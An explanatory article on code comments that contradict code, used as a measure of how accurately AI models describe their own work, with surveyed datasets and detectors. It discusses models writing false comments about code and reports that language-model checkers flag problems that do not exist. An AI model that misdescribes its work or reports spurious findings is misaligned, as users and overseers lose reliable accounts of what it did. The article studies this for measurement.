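# Code comments that contradict the code, as a measure of how accurately AI models describe their own work

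## What a code comment claims, and when it is a model's description of its own work

A code comment is text in a computer program that is meant for human readers and does not affect what the program does. Programmers use comments to record what a piece of code is for, how to call it and what it returns. A code-comment inconsistency occurs when a comment contains a false statement about the code, often because someone changed the code without updating the comment.

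Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write code and comments together, and the two can disagree from the start. When one model writes both, a false comment means the model has misdescribed its own output, and anyone who has the code can confirm the error. Researchers studying how accurately AI models describe their own work rarely find a description so close to the work it describes.

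### Comments, docstrings and Javadoc tags

In Python, a comment starts with a hash sign and runs to the end of the line. Java and C++ use two slashes, or a slash and an asterisk to open a longer block. The compiler or interpreter, the software that translates or runs source code, ignores comments.

Docstrings are a more structured kind of comment. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), which sets out Python's conventions for them, defines a docstring as quoted text that comes first in a function, class or module. Python attaches this text to the function so that help tools can display it while the program runs, but deleting it ordinarily leaves the function's behaviour unchanged. *PEP 257* asks that a docstring cover the function's arguments, return value, side effects and exceptions (error signals that interrupt a program until another part of it handles them). It also asks for commands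 such as "Return the pathname" rather than descriptions such as "Returns the pathname". A docstring in that form can be read as an instruction to whoever writes the code or as a report on code that already exists, and this ambiguity matters a good deal when a model writes both the docstring and the code.

Java's counterpart is the documentation comment, or Javadoc, named after the tool that turns such comments into web pages. Oracle, which maintains the language, specifies that the comment has a main description followed by tags. In a comment on a method, which is a function that belongs to a class, `@param` introduces the description of one input, `@return` the description of the result, and `@throws` an exception that the method might throw. Each tag holds a narrow claim in a fixed place, which makes Javadoc easier to check than free prose. Researchers in this field mostly use "comment"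 in a broad sense that includes docstrings and Javadoc.

### A claim that one call refutes

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, gave language models 180 methods from established Java projects, without their comments, and asked for new ones. One of the methods has to do with the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Here is part of the comment that GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote for it, above the lines of code that it concerns:

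```java
/** @throws MathException if the shape parameter is not positive ... */
if (a <= 0.0) { ret = Double.NaN; }
...
return ret;
```

`Double.NaN` is the special value "not a number", which computer arithmetic uses for results that have no meaning. The full comment contains several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The model identified `a` as the shape parameter, which Kang and colleagues accept as correct. It also wrote that the method throws a `MathException` when `a` is not positive or when the upper bound of the integral is negative. The first of these conditions is wrong, because the method returns NaN instead. The lines above don't show whether the second is right.

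To expose the false claim, it is enough to call the method once with a negative shape parameter. Kang and colleagues do not give the method's name; suppose it is `gammaP`:

```java
gammaP(-1.0, 2.0);   // expected from the comment: MathException; result: NaN
```

The person who runs this line doesn't need to know anything about the gamma function. A developer who trusted the comment would write code to catch an exception that never occurs, and the NaN would pass unnoticed into later calculations.

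Adobe's *Class Gamma*, a page of Javadoc for the gamma routines of the Apache Commons Math library, probably covers the same method. The programmers wrote there that a `MathException` occurs if the algorithm fails to converge. If this is the right method, the exception is real and the model attached it to the wrong condition, which is a harder mistake to notice than an invented exception. Programmers also routinely test the inputs in question. For example, a test in a later Apache Commons library passes NaN, 0 and −1 as the argument `a` of that library's own gamma routine.

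A code comment can be checked against the code it describes, which is usually a few lines away and can be run as often as one likes. Most other text that a model writes is harder to check, since verifying a paragraph of history requires other texts and verifying advice may take years. Java's maintainers made checking documentation against code a policy long before language models wrote code. According to Oracle's *Requirements for Writing Java API Specifications*, last updated in 2003, the comment on each method has to state what causes each exception, and the kit that decides whether a version of Java counts as compatible includes a test for every assertion in the documentation. Such tests have a limit, because no number of calls consistent with a claim about all non-positive inputs can prove it, although a single call can refute it.

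Running the code cannot settle every claim in a comment. Kang and colleagues sort the errors they found into four types. In the first, which includes the gamma comment, the model misdescribes behaviour that is in plain view. In the second, the behaviour is in other code that the method calls. For example, a model wrote that a returned object contains start and end positions in the source file, but the object's class has no such fields. Tests can often expose errors of both types. The third type is a reference to something that does not exist, such as a method `addOption` that is nowhere in the relevant classes. Kang and colleagues consider these errors hard to detect automatically, though a plain search for the name would have caught that one. The fourth type concerns intent. A model wrote that a file-compression method accepts every option on a certain list, when the developers had meant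 to support only four of them. Nothing in the method or its class reveals this, so checking such a claim requires a source other than the code.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026), which describes a detection tool of the same name, divides code-comment inconsistencies into three kinds and illustrates each with a function from a real project. The examples below are simplified Python versions of those functions.

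An over-promise is an inconsistency in which the comment describes behaviour that the code does not implement. The original comes from the data-analysis library pandas:

```python
# Store True for every successful calculation with numexpr.
def set_test_mode(v): state.mode = v; state.results = []
```

The function sets a mode and empties a list of results, but it never stores a `True`. Whether the comment contradicts the code depends on how much of the code the reader sees, since another pandas function could store a `True` while the mode is on.

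A direct mismatch is an inconsistency in which the comment and the code conflict logically, as in this function from Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web services:

```python
# Return the highest order index plus 1.
def root_count(items): return max(i.order_index for i in items)
```

The code returns the highest index and adds nothing to it. The gamma comment is also a direct mismatch, because the comment and the code give different outcomes for the same input. One could also classify it as an over-promise, because the exception is missing. The choice makes little difference, since Xu and colleagues count both kinds as incorrect.

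An under-promise is a comment that leaves out something the code does. In the text-recognition program Tesseract, a function moves to the start of a list before it fetches an element, and its comment does not mention the move:

```python
# Return the element at position n.
def get(n): it.move_to_first(); return it.data_relative(n)
```

A comment that under-promises is incomplete but not false. Xu and colleagues set under-promises aside, which is reasonable for their purpose because a comment that left nothing out would be as long as the code. But the category is broad enough to include a comment that reads "Load the settings file" above a function that loads the file and then deletes it. A count of false comments will miss such omissions, however much they matter to the user.

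When a comment contradicts the code, either one may be wrong. In the Hoppscotch case, as Xu and colleagues point out, the programmer may have forgotten to add 1 or may have written the wrong specification. This is a serious difficulty for maintenance, because someone has to decide which to fix. It is less serious for measuring how accurately a model describes its own work, because in either case the comment is an incorrect description of the code the model delivered.

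### When a description is a self-description

A language model may describe code that someone gave it, code that it wrote, actions that it took, or its own reasoning. The gamma comment describes code that people wrote and GPT-3 received in its prompt. The mistake is therefore about somebody else's work, whether or not the code was also in GPT-3's training data. All 540 comments that Kang and colleagues examined also describe code that people wrote and gave to a model. About a fifth of the comments by GPT-4, the most accurate of the three models, contained a false statement.

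Self-description is text in which a model describes what it produced, what it did or how it reasoned. The simplest case is a comment on code the model wrote. A model working as an agent runs commands and edits files on a user's behalf. Its trajectory is the record of its messages, commands, edits and tool results, and its work report is its account to the user of what it did and achieved. A model can also describe how it reasoned in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer.

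A model's error rate in describing other people's code may not apply to code it wrote itself. A model that has just written a function has its plan and drafts available, which should help it describe the function accurately. But it may also describe what it intended to write rather than what it wrote, an error it can't make about someone else's code.

A model's comment states a plan if the model writes it before the code, and a result if it writes it afterwards. Language models produce text in order, so a comment written first influences the code that follows. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence by placing comments from a stronger model at the start of a weaker model's answer to a programming problem. Comments that described a correct solution raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 17.2 percentage points on average.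 When the researchers changed a single step or algorithm name in those comments, the gain disappeared for all four models tested. Comments on a different problem lowered the share by 20.8 points. The experiment is not quite a test of self-description, because the comments came from another model, but it indicates that code tends to follow the comment above it.

A model might write the comment "sort the list, then remove duplicates" for code that only sorts. If it wrote the comment before the code, it departed from its plan without updating the comment. If it wrote the comment afterwards, it misreported what it had done. The finished file looks much the same in both cases. Docstrings and Javadoc appear above the code they describe, which suggests a plan, but an agent can insert them afterwards, and a model with a chain of thought may have drafted the whole function before writing the first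 visible line. Establishing the order requires a trajectory that includes the drafts.

A comment can also accurately describe code that does not work. If a model implements a wrong plan exactly and describes that plan in a comment, the program fails even though the comment is accurate, so testing whether the code solves the user's problem does not show whether the comment is true.

A self-description has output accuracy if it is true of the thing produced or the action taken. Checking this means examining the thing or the record of the action. Kang and colleagues count a comment as inaccurate if any phrase in it is false. They prefer this yes-or-no judgment to the rating scales used in earlier work because, they argue, nobody knows what an average accuracy of 3.41 means.

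A self-description has process faithfulness if it reflects what actually led the model to its output. The output alone can't show this, because very different computations can produce the same line of code. Pan and colleagues distinguish comments that describe what the code does ("Sort the array") from comments that explain a choice ("Use dynamic programming because subproblems repeat"). We can run the code to check whether it sorts the array, and analyze the problem to check whether subproblems repeat, but neither check shows whether the model chose dynamic programming for that reason. Such explanations are common, making up between 18.1% and 40.7% of comment lines among models with nearly equal scores.

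Researchers do not agree on how to define faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning, and separates it from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation may still be wrong about the computation. Because nobody can observe that reasoning directly, researchers use indirect measures, which can disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the more practical criterion that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Models may also be unable to report on their own processes. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adopts Sarkar's argument that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process.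 These problems do not prevent output accuracy, because a model can describe a function correctly by rereading it, without any knowledge of its own workings.

### The counts behind a detector's score

People cannot read every comment, so researchers build detectors, which are programs that flag comments they classify as inconsistent with the code. Just-in-time detection checks a comment when someone changes the code, and uses that change as input. Post hoc detection checks it later, using only the current comment and code. When a model has just written a comment for new code, there is no earlier version to compare, so post hoc detection is usually the relevant kind.

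Xu and colleagues tried DocPrism on 52 Python functions that two people had already labelled by hand, counting only over-promises and direct mismatches as inconsistent. The precision and accuracy they report imply these counts:

| | Inconsistent | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 44 | 45 |
| Total | 6 | 46 | 52 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are inconsistent, here 5 of 7, or 0.71. Recall is the share of inconsistent cases that the detector flags, 5 of 6, or 0.83. Specificity is the share of consistent cases that it leaves unflagged, 44 of 46, or 0.96. Prevalence is the share of all cases in the population that are inconsistent, 6 of 52, or about 12%, and doesn't depend on the detector.

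Xu and colleagues report a recall of 0.71, which seems to be a mistake. Their precision is also 0.71, so their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would have to be 0.71 too, but they report 0.77. With only six inconsistent functions, one more miss would lower recall from 0.83, the value that fits their F1 score, to 0.67.

DocPrism flagged 7 functions when 6 were actually inconsistent. The share it flagged was close to the true prevalence largely by luck, because its two false alarms and one miss nearly cancel out. If only 10 of 1,000 comments were inconsistent, a detector with the same recall and specificity would flag about 51, and about 43 of those would be false alarms.

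## How datasets of mismatched comments are built and labelled

The scores in the DocPrism trial depend on two people who read 52 functions and decided which comments were false. For a larger trial, Xu and colleagues spent 5 to 15 minutes labelling each function, usually taking longer when they had to read other functions that it called. Even at 5 minutes each, 40,000 examples would take one person more than 3,000 hours.

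Researchers who want many examples take their labels from a source that requires less work, usually a project's version history, which records every change developers save (a "commit"). The choice of source affects how accurate the labels are and determines what kind of false comment a detector learns to recognise.

### Pairing the old comment with the new code

Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*, built a set that many later detectors use, under the name JITDATA. They searched the commits of open-source Java projects for methods that a developer had changed. Each change gives an old comment C₁ with its old method M₁, and a new comment C₂ with its new method M₂. The labelling rule pairs the old comment with the new method:

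- If C₁ and C₂ differ, the pair (C₁, M₂) counts as inconsistent.
- If C₁ and C₂ are the same, the pair (C₁, M₂) counts as consistent.

The rule assumes that a developer who edits a comment along with the code does so because the code change would have made the old comment false, and that a developer who leaves the comment alone has good reason to. Each example concerns one `@return` tag, one `@param` tag or one summary (the first sentence of the main description).

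The rule works well on this change from the database project Apache Calcite Avatica, abridged here:

```java
/** Looks up a field ... and if found returns its ordinal. */
static int lookupField(...)              { ... return i; ...     return -1; }    // M1
static RelDataTypeField lookupField(...) { ... return field; ... return null; }  // M2
```

The old method returned a field's position in a list (its ordinal), or −1 if no field had the right name. The new method returns the field itself, or null. The updated comment drops the ordinal and mentions null, so C₁ and C₂ differ and the rule labels the old comment inconsistent with the new code. The label is correct, because a programmer who relied on the old comment would expect a number.

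The rule mislabels comments that developers merely reword. *CCISOLVER* (Zhong, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from JITDATA in which the comment began "Check if specified address is allowed" before the change and "Checks if specified address is allowed" after it. Because the two versions differ, the old one counts as inconsistent, even though the added "s" doesn't affect whether the comment is true.

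The rule also fails when a developer forgets to update the comment. Zhong and colleagues give an example from spring-data-mongodb, a Java library for the MongoDB database. A method that used to take a `DBObject` now takes a `Document`, but its comment still describes parsing a "raw DBObject result". If the developers committed the change in that form, C₁ and C₂ are the same and the rule labels the pair consistent. This error is a problem in a training set because the detector is supposed to find forgotten comments.

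Panthaplackel and colleagues knew of both problems and added filters. They dropped examples in which the comment had changed only in formatting or spelling. They kept examples with `@return` and summary comments only if a return statement or the return type had changed, and those with `@param` comments only if the name or type of an argument had changed. To reduce the number of comments that developers had forgotten to update, they used only popular projects, which they expected to be well maintained.

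Before balancing, 21,218 inconsistent and 161,483 consistent examples remained. Discarding most of the consistent ones made the two labels equally common and gave the final 40,688 pairs from 1,518 projects. The even split is a design decision, so it doesn't measure how often comments are false.

One of the researchers, with more than eight years of Java experience, then read part of the test data to assemble a clean sample of 300 examples. This person rejected 26–28% of the examples labelled inconsistent and 8–12% of those labelled consistent. The rejected examples included some that were unclear or useless, such as the comment "document me", although Xu and colleagues cite the percentages as rates of wrong labels. Across both labels, 11% of the examples were mislabelled, 3% were too uncertain to judge and 6% were poor for other reasons.

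### Cleaning the labels with rules and models

Zhong and colleagues were more critical of the labels. Two of them read 600 examples labelled inconsistent, 200 for each type of comment, and judged 274 of them (45.67%) to be consistent. Summaries had the most errors, with 111 of 200 mislabelled. In 219 of the 274 errors, the developer had added or removed information, and the other 55 came from typos, capital letters or rewording.

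Those 219 cases probably account for much of the gap between the two hand checks. If a developer adds a detail to a comment, the old version was only incomplete, though a lenient reader might still accept the label "inconsistent". Removals are harder to judge. In one example, "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" became "Removes the account from the database". The old wording is false if the new method no longer uses the primary key, but harmless otherwise. The two readers agreed fairly well before discussing their differences, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but they applied the same definition.

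Zhong and colleagues built a cleaner set, CCIBench, from JITDATA in three steps. These included removing 337 duplicates and writing rules to catch trivial edits to comments, such as changing a single word by fewer than four characters. Most of these rules apply only if the old word does not appear in the old code, presumably because a small change to a word that does appear there could reflect a renamed variable.

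Rules like these cannot detect whether added or removed information made a comment false, so Zhong and colleagues used three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, to check whether each remaining comment conflicted with the code. They kept the examples that at least two models marked as conflicting. The resulting set has 22,360 pairs. The number of summaries fell the most, from 10,498 to 3,722.

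Zhong and colleagues at one point call all 22,360 pairs verified inconsistencies, but that number includes pairs labelled consistent. In their test set, 1,065 of the 2,130 pairs are inconsistent. If the training data has the same balance, about 55% of JITDATA's inconsistent examples were kept, close to the 54% that the two readers had accepted. The similar rates are encouraging but don't show that the models kept the right examples. Two people checked a further sample of 300 by hand, with its inconsistent examples drawn from those on which all three models agreed. Zhong and colleagues describe no similar check for forgotten comments among the examples labelled consistent.

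*Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) reports that every model tested scored higher on CCIBench, the cleaned set, than on JITDATA. The paper's own model had an F1 score of 90.9 on JITDATA and 93.4 on CCIBench. Better labels could explain the gain, but so could easier examples, because the vote removes any real inconsistency that two of the three models miss, and some of those must be subtle.

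### Reading commits, sampling current code and planting faults

Every inconsistent pair in JITDATA and CCIBench combines an old comment with the new version of its method. Xu and colleagues point out that the two never appeared together in the project, because the developer replaced the comment in the same commit that changed the code. The old comment would have become outdated if the developer had not replaced it.

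For *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) wanted real mismatches in code they could run. They searched 28 Java projects for commits that mention Javadoc and read 4,474 of them, looking for changes that touched only the documentation and corrected a false statement. They used the version just before each fix as an inconsistent example. They ignored formatting, links, new documentation, simple renamings of parameters and most typos. This gave them 107 methods from 55 commits. After much work to get old versions of the projects to compile, they could run 71 of the methods.

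One example is the comment on `startsWithAny`, a method in the Apache Commons Lang library that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. The comment described the check as case-insensitive, but `HELLO` does not match `hell`. The developers later corrected that one word. A filter that discards every small edit would have removed this example.

For consistent examples, Kiecker and colleagues combined the 71 corrected versions with 743 other documented methods from the same classes, for a total of 814. They assume that a developer who fixed one comment would have noticed other errors in the class, and they acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than a fix. The inconsistent examples are trustworthy but selective. They include only mismatches that someone noticed and in which the comment was wrong, because commits that fixed the code instead did not qualify.

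Xu and colleagues sampled functions with their comments as they stood, instead of using version history. They chose five popular projects in each of four programming languages and drew up to 100 documented functions at random from each project, 1,991 in total. This gives a more representative sample and lowers the risk that a language model saw the corrected comment during its training. But the functions come without labels, and to save time the team labelled only the 337 that DocPrism flagged. They confirmed an inconsistency in 211 of these, or 11% of the whole sample. Nobody read the other 1,654, so the true share is probably higher, and the set can be used to measure a detector's precision but not its recall. One person labelled each function, and a second person also labelled 200 of them, with a kappa of 0.74 between the two sets of labels.

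Researchers can also create mismatches by planting faults in code, so that they know the labels in advance. Lee, An and Yoo (2025), in *METAMON*, made 29,806 altered versions of the code in five Java projects. In one, a method that should extract `line` from `line.separator` starts one character too late and returns `ine`. They used a test-generating tool to record what the altered code did, and assembled 4,741 tests with wrong expected results and 4,741 with correct ones, each paired with the documentation. Kiecker and colleagues object that a fault may change an internal detail the documentation doesn't cover, and that altered code can be nonsense no programmer would write.

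Planting faults lets researchers control the difficulty. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (2026) uses 456 Java methods, each in six variants, with conflicts at three levels. Heavy faults openly contradict the comment, normal ones appear only for particular inputs, and subtle ones affect only corner cases.

| Dataset | Source of the mismatch | Who labelled it | Does the code run? | Languages |
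|---|---|---|---|---|
| JITDATA (Panthaplackel and colleagues) | Old comment paired with new code | A rule; one person checked a sample | No | Java |
| CCIBench (Zhong and colleagues) | The same pairs, filtered | The same rule, then a vote of three models; two people checked a sample | No | Java |
| CASCADE (Kiecker and colleagues) | Comment that developers later corrected | Researchers, relying on the developers' fix | Yes | Java |
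| DocPrism (Xu and colleagues) | Comment as it stands in current code | Researchers, for flagged functions only | Not tested; labelled by reading | Python, TypeScript, C++, Java |
| METAMON (Lee and colleagues) | Fault planted in the code | Nobody; the label follows from the fault | Yes | Java |

### A detector that works on one dataset and fails on another

C4RLLaMA is a detector made by fine-tuning CodeLLaMA, a language model for code, on JITDATA. Xu and colleagues retrained it with the published scripts and obtained nearly the same scores. They then ran it on the 500 Java functions in their own sample, and it flagged all 500. Because JITDATA contains single tags and summaries rather than whole Javadoc comments, they also split the documentation into 1,159 such pieces, of which the detector flagged 1,158.

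C4RLLaMA proposes a correction for each comment it flags. In a manual check of its output on a sample of 50 functions, a flag counted as right only if the correction altered a passage that was actually wrong. Its precision was 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14). The same measure gave a precision of 0.83 on a sample of JITDATA summaries, so the measure's strictness alone is unlikely to explain the low score. The precision of DocPrism, which uses a general language model without further training, fell less between the two samples, from 0.78 to 0.58.

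Part of C4RLLaMA's drop in precision comes from the lower prevalence of inconsistent comments. Half the examples in JITDATA are inconsistent by design, compared with a confirmed 11% of DocPrism's functions. On JITDATA's own labels, C4RLLaMA has a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87, so it flags about 11% of the consistent examples. With the same recall and false alarm rate, its precision would be about 0.50 if 11% of comments were inconsistent. The rest of the drop, from 0.50 to 0.08, is a real failure. A precision of 0.08 is roughly what one would expect here from a detector that flags everything, since such a detector's precision can't exceed the prevalence.

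Kiecker and colleagues also retrained C4RLLaMA and tested it on a balanced selection of 71 inconsistent and 71 corrected methods. It flagged a little over a third of them, and its precision was 0.53 at best, when random guessing would give 0.50. Each false comment in their data is paired with a corrected version, and the code is the same for both. In more than half the cases where C4RLLaMA flagged the false comment, it also flagged the corrected one, so it was often responding to something other than the error. DocChecker, another detector trained on JITDATA, flagged nearly every method in one of its two configurations.

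Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between JITDATA's artificial pairs and comments in real code. The make-up of the data partly supports this. Panthaplackel and colleagues tried an old rule of thumb that flags a `@param` comment unless it begins with the name of one of the method's parameters. On the full test set, it had a precision of 0.88 and recall of 0.89 for `@param` comments, so a detector could do well on them largely by noticing renamed parameters. Only about a fifth of the 352 separate inconsistencies that Xu and colleagues confirmed in real functions concerned names, types or parameter lists. In most of the rest, the comment contradicted what the code does or described features it lacks.

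### Stale comments and fresh ones

Apart from the planted faults, nearly all these labels record comments that people wrote for one version of the code and a later version made false, or would have made false if the developer had not intervened. A possible exception is the error in `startsWithAny`, which Kiecker and colleagues think came from copying the comment of a similar method. If so, the comment was wrong from the start. DocPrism's sample may contain more such cases, because a snapshot of current code doesn't show when a comment became false.

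When a model writes a function and its comment together, the comment can't be left over from an earlier version of the code. The model will probably get the parameter names right, because it has just chosen them, and its errors may more closely resemble the wrong condition in the gamma comment. A detector's score on JITDATA is weak evidence that it would catch those errors, because C4RLLaMA's score did not carry over even to other Java comments written by people.

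None of the datasets in the table pairs a model's comment with code that the same model wrote. Kang and colleagues examined 540 model-written comments, but these describe other people's code. Kiecker and colleagues rejected them as a benchmark because they lack the variety and messiness of developers' comments. That reason is sound when the aim is to maintain human documentation, but a test of how accurately models describe their own work should pair models' comments with code they wrote themselves.

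## Detectors that compare the comment with the code by reading

Most detectors check a comment by reading it alongside the code without running anything, so they can handle code that no longer compiles or that depends on software that isn't installed. The oldest extract a precise rule from a comment and search the program for violations. Later ones are neural networks trained on labelled pairs of comments and code, and the newest ask a general language model whether the two agree. Newer detectors cover more kinds of comment, but it is harder to say what their flags mean.

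### Turning comments into rules

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007), in *iComment*, presented what they call the first tool to check comments in ordinary English against source code. It covers two topics, function calls and locks. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once, because only the part that holds the lock may proceed. Comments about locks often impose a duty on other code, as in this driver from the Linux kernel, simplified here:

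```c
/* Caller must hold instance lock! */
int reset_hardware() { ... }

int bus_reset() { reset_hardware(); }   // calls it without taking the lock
```

iComment takes the whole source code of a program as input. It collects the comments that contain the word "lock" together with a word that often accompanies it, such as "hold" or "acquire". A decision tree, trained on a sample of comments that people labelled by hand, then assigns each comment to one of 12 templates, for example "⟨lock⟩ must be claimed before entering ⟨function⟩". Grammatical analysis of the sentence and analysis of the program fill in the blanks.

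The tool checks each rule by static analysis, which means examining the possible paths through a program without running it. It counts the places where the code obeys or violates the rule and computes the share that obey it. If this share is above a threshold such as 80%, the tool treats the comment as correct and reports the violations as bugs. For example, if nine callers of a function acquire the lock and one does not, the share is 90%, so the tool reports a bug in the tenth caller. If the share of violations exceeds about 75%, it reports the comment as wrong. Linux developers confirmed and fixed the missing lock in the driver above. In a similar case in Mozilla, the developers agreed that the code was right and that they should have deleted the comment.

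Tan and colleagues extracted 1,832 rules across Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache and found 60 real inconsistencies, which they classified as 33 bugs and 27 bad comments. Developers had confirmed 19 of the 60 by publication. Of the tool's reports, 38.8% were false alarms, so its precision was 0.61.

The tool's coverage is a more serious limitation. Linux and Mozilla alone had about 1.5 million lines of comments, so iComment extracted fewer than one rule per 800 lines. Tan and colleagues left out comments that only explain a piece of code, such as "Find out where the IO space is". They argued that such comments are usually right, because they sit next to the code they explain, and do less harm when wrong. Leaving them out made sense for finding bugs in Linux, but it excludes much of what a language model writes about its own code.

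Some later tools are more precise and even narrower. *Leveraging Large Language Model to Assist Detecting Rust Code Comment Inconsistency* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes RustC4, which checks Rust comments that warn when code will "panic", or stop with an error. According to Xu and colleagues, RustC4 uses a language model to extract three types of constraint from the comment: the range of an integer, whether a collection may be empty, and which positions in a list are valid. It then compares them with constraints that static analysis finds in the code. MPChecker does something similar for Python libraries, with rules that involve several parameters at once. It finds the constraints in the code by symbolic execution, which traces a program with symbols in place of actual values.

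Both tools have a precision above 0.95 because they compare one formal constraint with another, which leaves little room for interpretation. This approach would suit the false claim in the gamma comment well, since that claim ties an exception to a range of values. A tool of this type would skip "Return the highest order index plus 1" because it fits none of these patterns. A precision of 0.95 on claims that fit a template therefore doesn't indicate how accurate the other claims are.

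### Training a classifier on labelled pairs

A trained classifier needs no templates. Panthaplackel and colleagues built the first one for JITDATA, and later papers call it Deep-JIT. Its input is one comment and one method, each split into tokens (words, symbols and parts of names). A neural network converts each token into a list of numbers and adjusts the list to reflect the surrounding tokens. An attention mechanism then estimates which parts of the code are most relevant to each word of the comment. Deep-JIT outputs a probability that the comment is inconsistent, but doesn't explain what is wrong.

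In the post hoc setting the network reads the current method. In the just-in-time setting it reads a list of edits instead. For a change in the storage system Alluxio, the list looks like this:

```text
KEEP      public static boolean containsKey(
REPLACE   String  ->  PropertyKey
KEEP      key) { return PROPERTIES.containsKey(key
INSERT    .toString()
KEEP      ); }
```

The type of `key` has changed, but the method still looks up the same key, so the comment on `key` remains true. In another example, from Apache Ignite, the developer has changed a method's return value from an array to a set, so the comment that describes it as an array is no longer true.

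Deep-JIT is much more accurate when it reads the edits. On the 300 hand-checked examples, half of them inconsistent, the three post hoc versions, which don't read the edits, were right 55% to 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The versions that read the edits were right 82% to 84% of the time. Adding information about each word, such as its part of speech and whether it also appears in the code, raised this to between 86% and 88%.

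Much of this gain requires no understanding of the code. Panthaplackel and colleagues also tried a rule that flags a comment if any of its words appears in code the developer deleted or replaced. The rule had an F1 score of 74.7 out of 100 on the same examples, while the best post hoc model had 67.9.

Nguyen and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that makes the edits so informative, which is that the comment was true of the old code. The detector only has to decide whether the change made it false. New code has no earlier version, so the just-in-time scores don't apply to it. The scores are also of limited help when a model later edits a function it wrote, because a comment that was false from the start can pass every just-in-time check as long as no edit touches the code it misdescribes.

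### Later classifiers and what their scores mean

DocChecker (Dau, Guo and Bui, 2023) is a post hoc detector. It starts from UniXcoder, a network with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) already trained on code and text. Dau and colleagues trained it further on three tasks: giving a comment and its own code similar numerical representations, classifying comment-code pairs as consistent or not, and writing a one-sentence summary of a function. They then trained it on JITDATA. DocChecker also writes a replacement for each comment it flags.

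DocChecker was 72.3% accurate on JITDATA's full test set, compared with 64.6% for GPT-3.5. Dau and colleagues present this as a clear win over much larger general models. But DocChecker was barely ahead on the 300 hand-checked examples, scoring 70.7% against 69.2% for CodeLlama, which had seen only three worked examples in its prompt. Part of DocChecker's lead on the full test set may therefore come from having learned the quirks of JITDATA's labels.

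*Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model* (Rong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents C4RLLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model takes a question, such as whether the code is consistent with the summary, followed by the code and the comment. It outputs a verdict and, if the verdict is "inconsistent", a corrected comment. In a manual check, 65.0% of its corrections were right when the input included the code change and 55.9% when it did not.

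Rong and colleagues show a training example in which the comment says that a method "returns ether a JSONObject or a JSONArry". The expected answer marks the comment as inconsistent and corrects only its spelling. A model trained on enough examples like this will learn to flag typos as inconsistencies.

Zhong and colleagues built CCISolver from two models: a small detector that reads the comment, the code and the edits, and a large language model that rewrites only the comments the detector flags. Since most comments need no repair, this took about 36% less time than the system they compared it with. After each round of training the detector, they had GPT-4o write examples similar to a tenth of those it had misclassified, for use in the next round. CCISolver's F1 score was 89.5 on the cleaned dataset CCIBench.

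CARL-CCI, which Nguyen and colleagues published in December 2025, has a more structured input. It lists the removed code and the added code separately before the comment, then gives the full sequence of edits, with labels showing which code is old and which is new. Removing the labels lowered the F1 score on JITDATA from 90.9 to 87.8. Removing a training objective that pushes the representations of consistent and inconsistent code-comment pairs apart lowered it only to 90.7, so almost all of the benefit came from the labels. With 110 million parameters, CARL-CCI also outperformed three models of about 7 billion parameters trained on the same data.

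The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on JITDATA. Nguyen and colleagues report the scores for CCISolver and for C4RLLaMA when it is given the code change. Xu and colleagues report the post hoc score for C4RLLaMA.

| Detector | Sees the change? | 300 checked examples | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-JIT | No | 63–65 | 66–67 |
| DocChecker | No | 73 | 74 |
| C4RLLaMA | No | Not reported | 88 |
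| Deep-JIT | Yes | 81–83 | 77–78 |
| Deep-JIT with word information | Yes | 86–87 | 80–81 |
| C4RLLaMA | Yes | 87 | 85 |
| CCISolver | Yes | 88 | 86 |
| CARL-CCI | Yes | 94 | 91 |

Unlike the smaller models, C4RLLaMA did about as well without the code change as with it. Perhaps a large model can work out from the current method what the smaller ones needed the edits for. It could also be relying on cues in the comment, such as a misspelling or a parameter name the method no longer has. The second explanation seems more likely, because C4RLLaMA flagged every function when Xu and colleagues ran it on real code.

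Possible labeling errors also make the highest scores on the full test set hard to interpret. The first manual check of JITDATA rejected 17% to 20% of the examples, and Xu and colleagues count all of these as wrong labels. If they are right, a detector that judged every comment correctly would agree with only 80% to 83% of the labels. CARL-CCI agrees with 91%, so it has probably learned, in part, to predict which comments developers edit. Its score on the checked examples shows that it also finds real inconsistencies.

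### Asking a language model directly

A general language model needs no labelled pairs, since one can ask it whether a comment matches the code. Xu and colleagues did this for their 1,991 real functions. With four fairly standard prompts, the open model LLaMA 3.1 70B flagged 90% to 97% of the functions, depending on the prompt and the programming language. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%, although its prompt included a definition of under-promises and an instruction not to report them.

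Omissions account for much of this. On the 52 functions with complete labels, 72% of what LLaMA reported under the simplest prompt was code the comment did not mention. The share fell to 44% when the model had to quote the conflicting passages and explain the conflict, and to 28% when the prompt also told it to ignore omissions.

Omissions explain only some of the incorrect findings. With that last and most detailed prompt, LLaMA still flagged 98% of the functions, and only 10% of its findings were correct. About six in ten findings were neither omissions nor real inconsistencies. A model asked to look for problems apparently reports some whether or not they exist.

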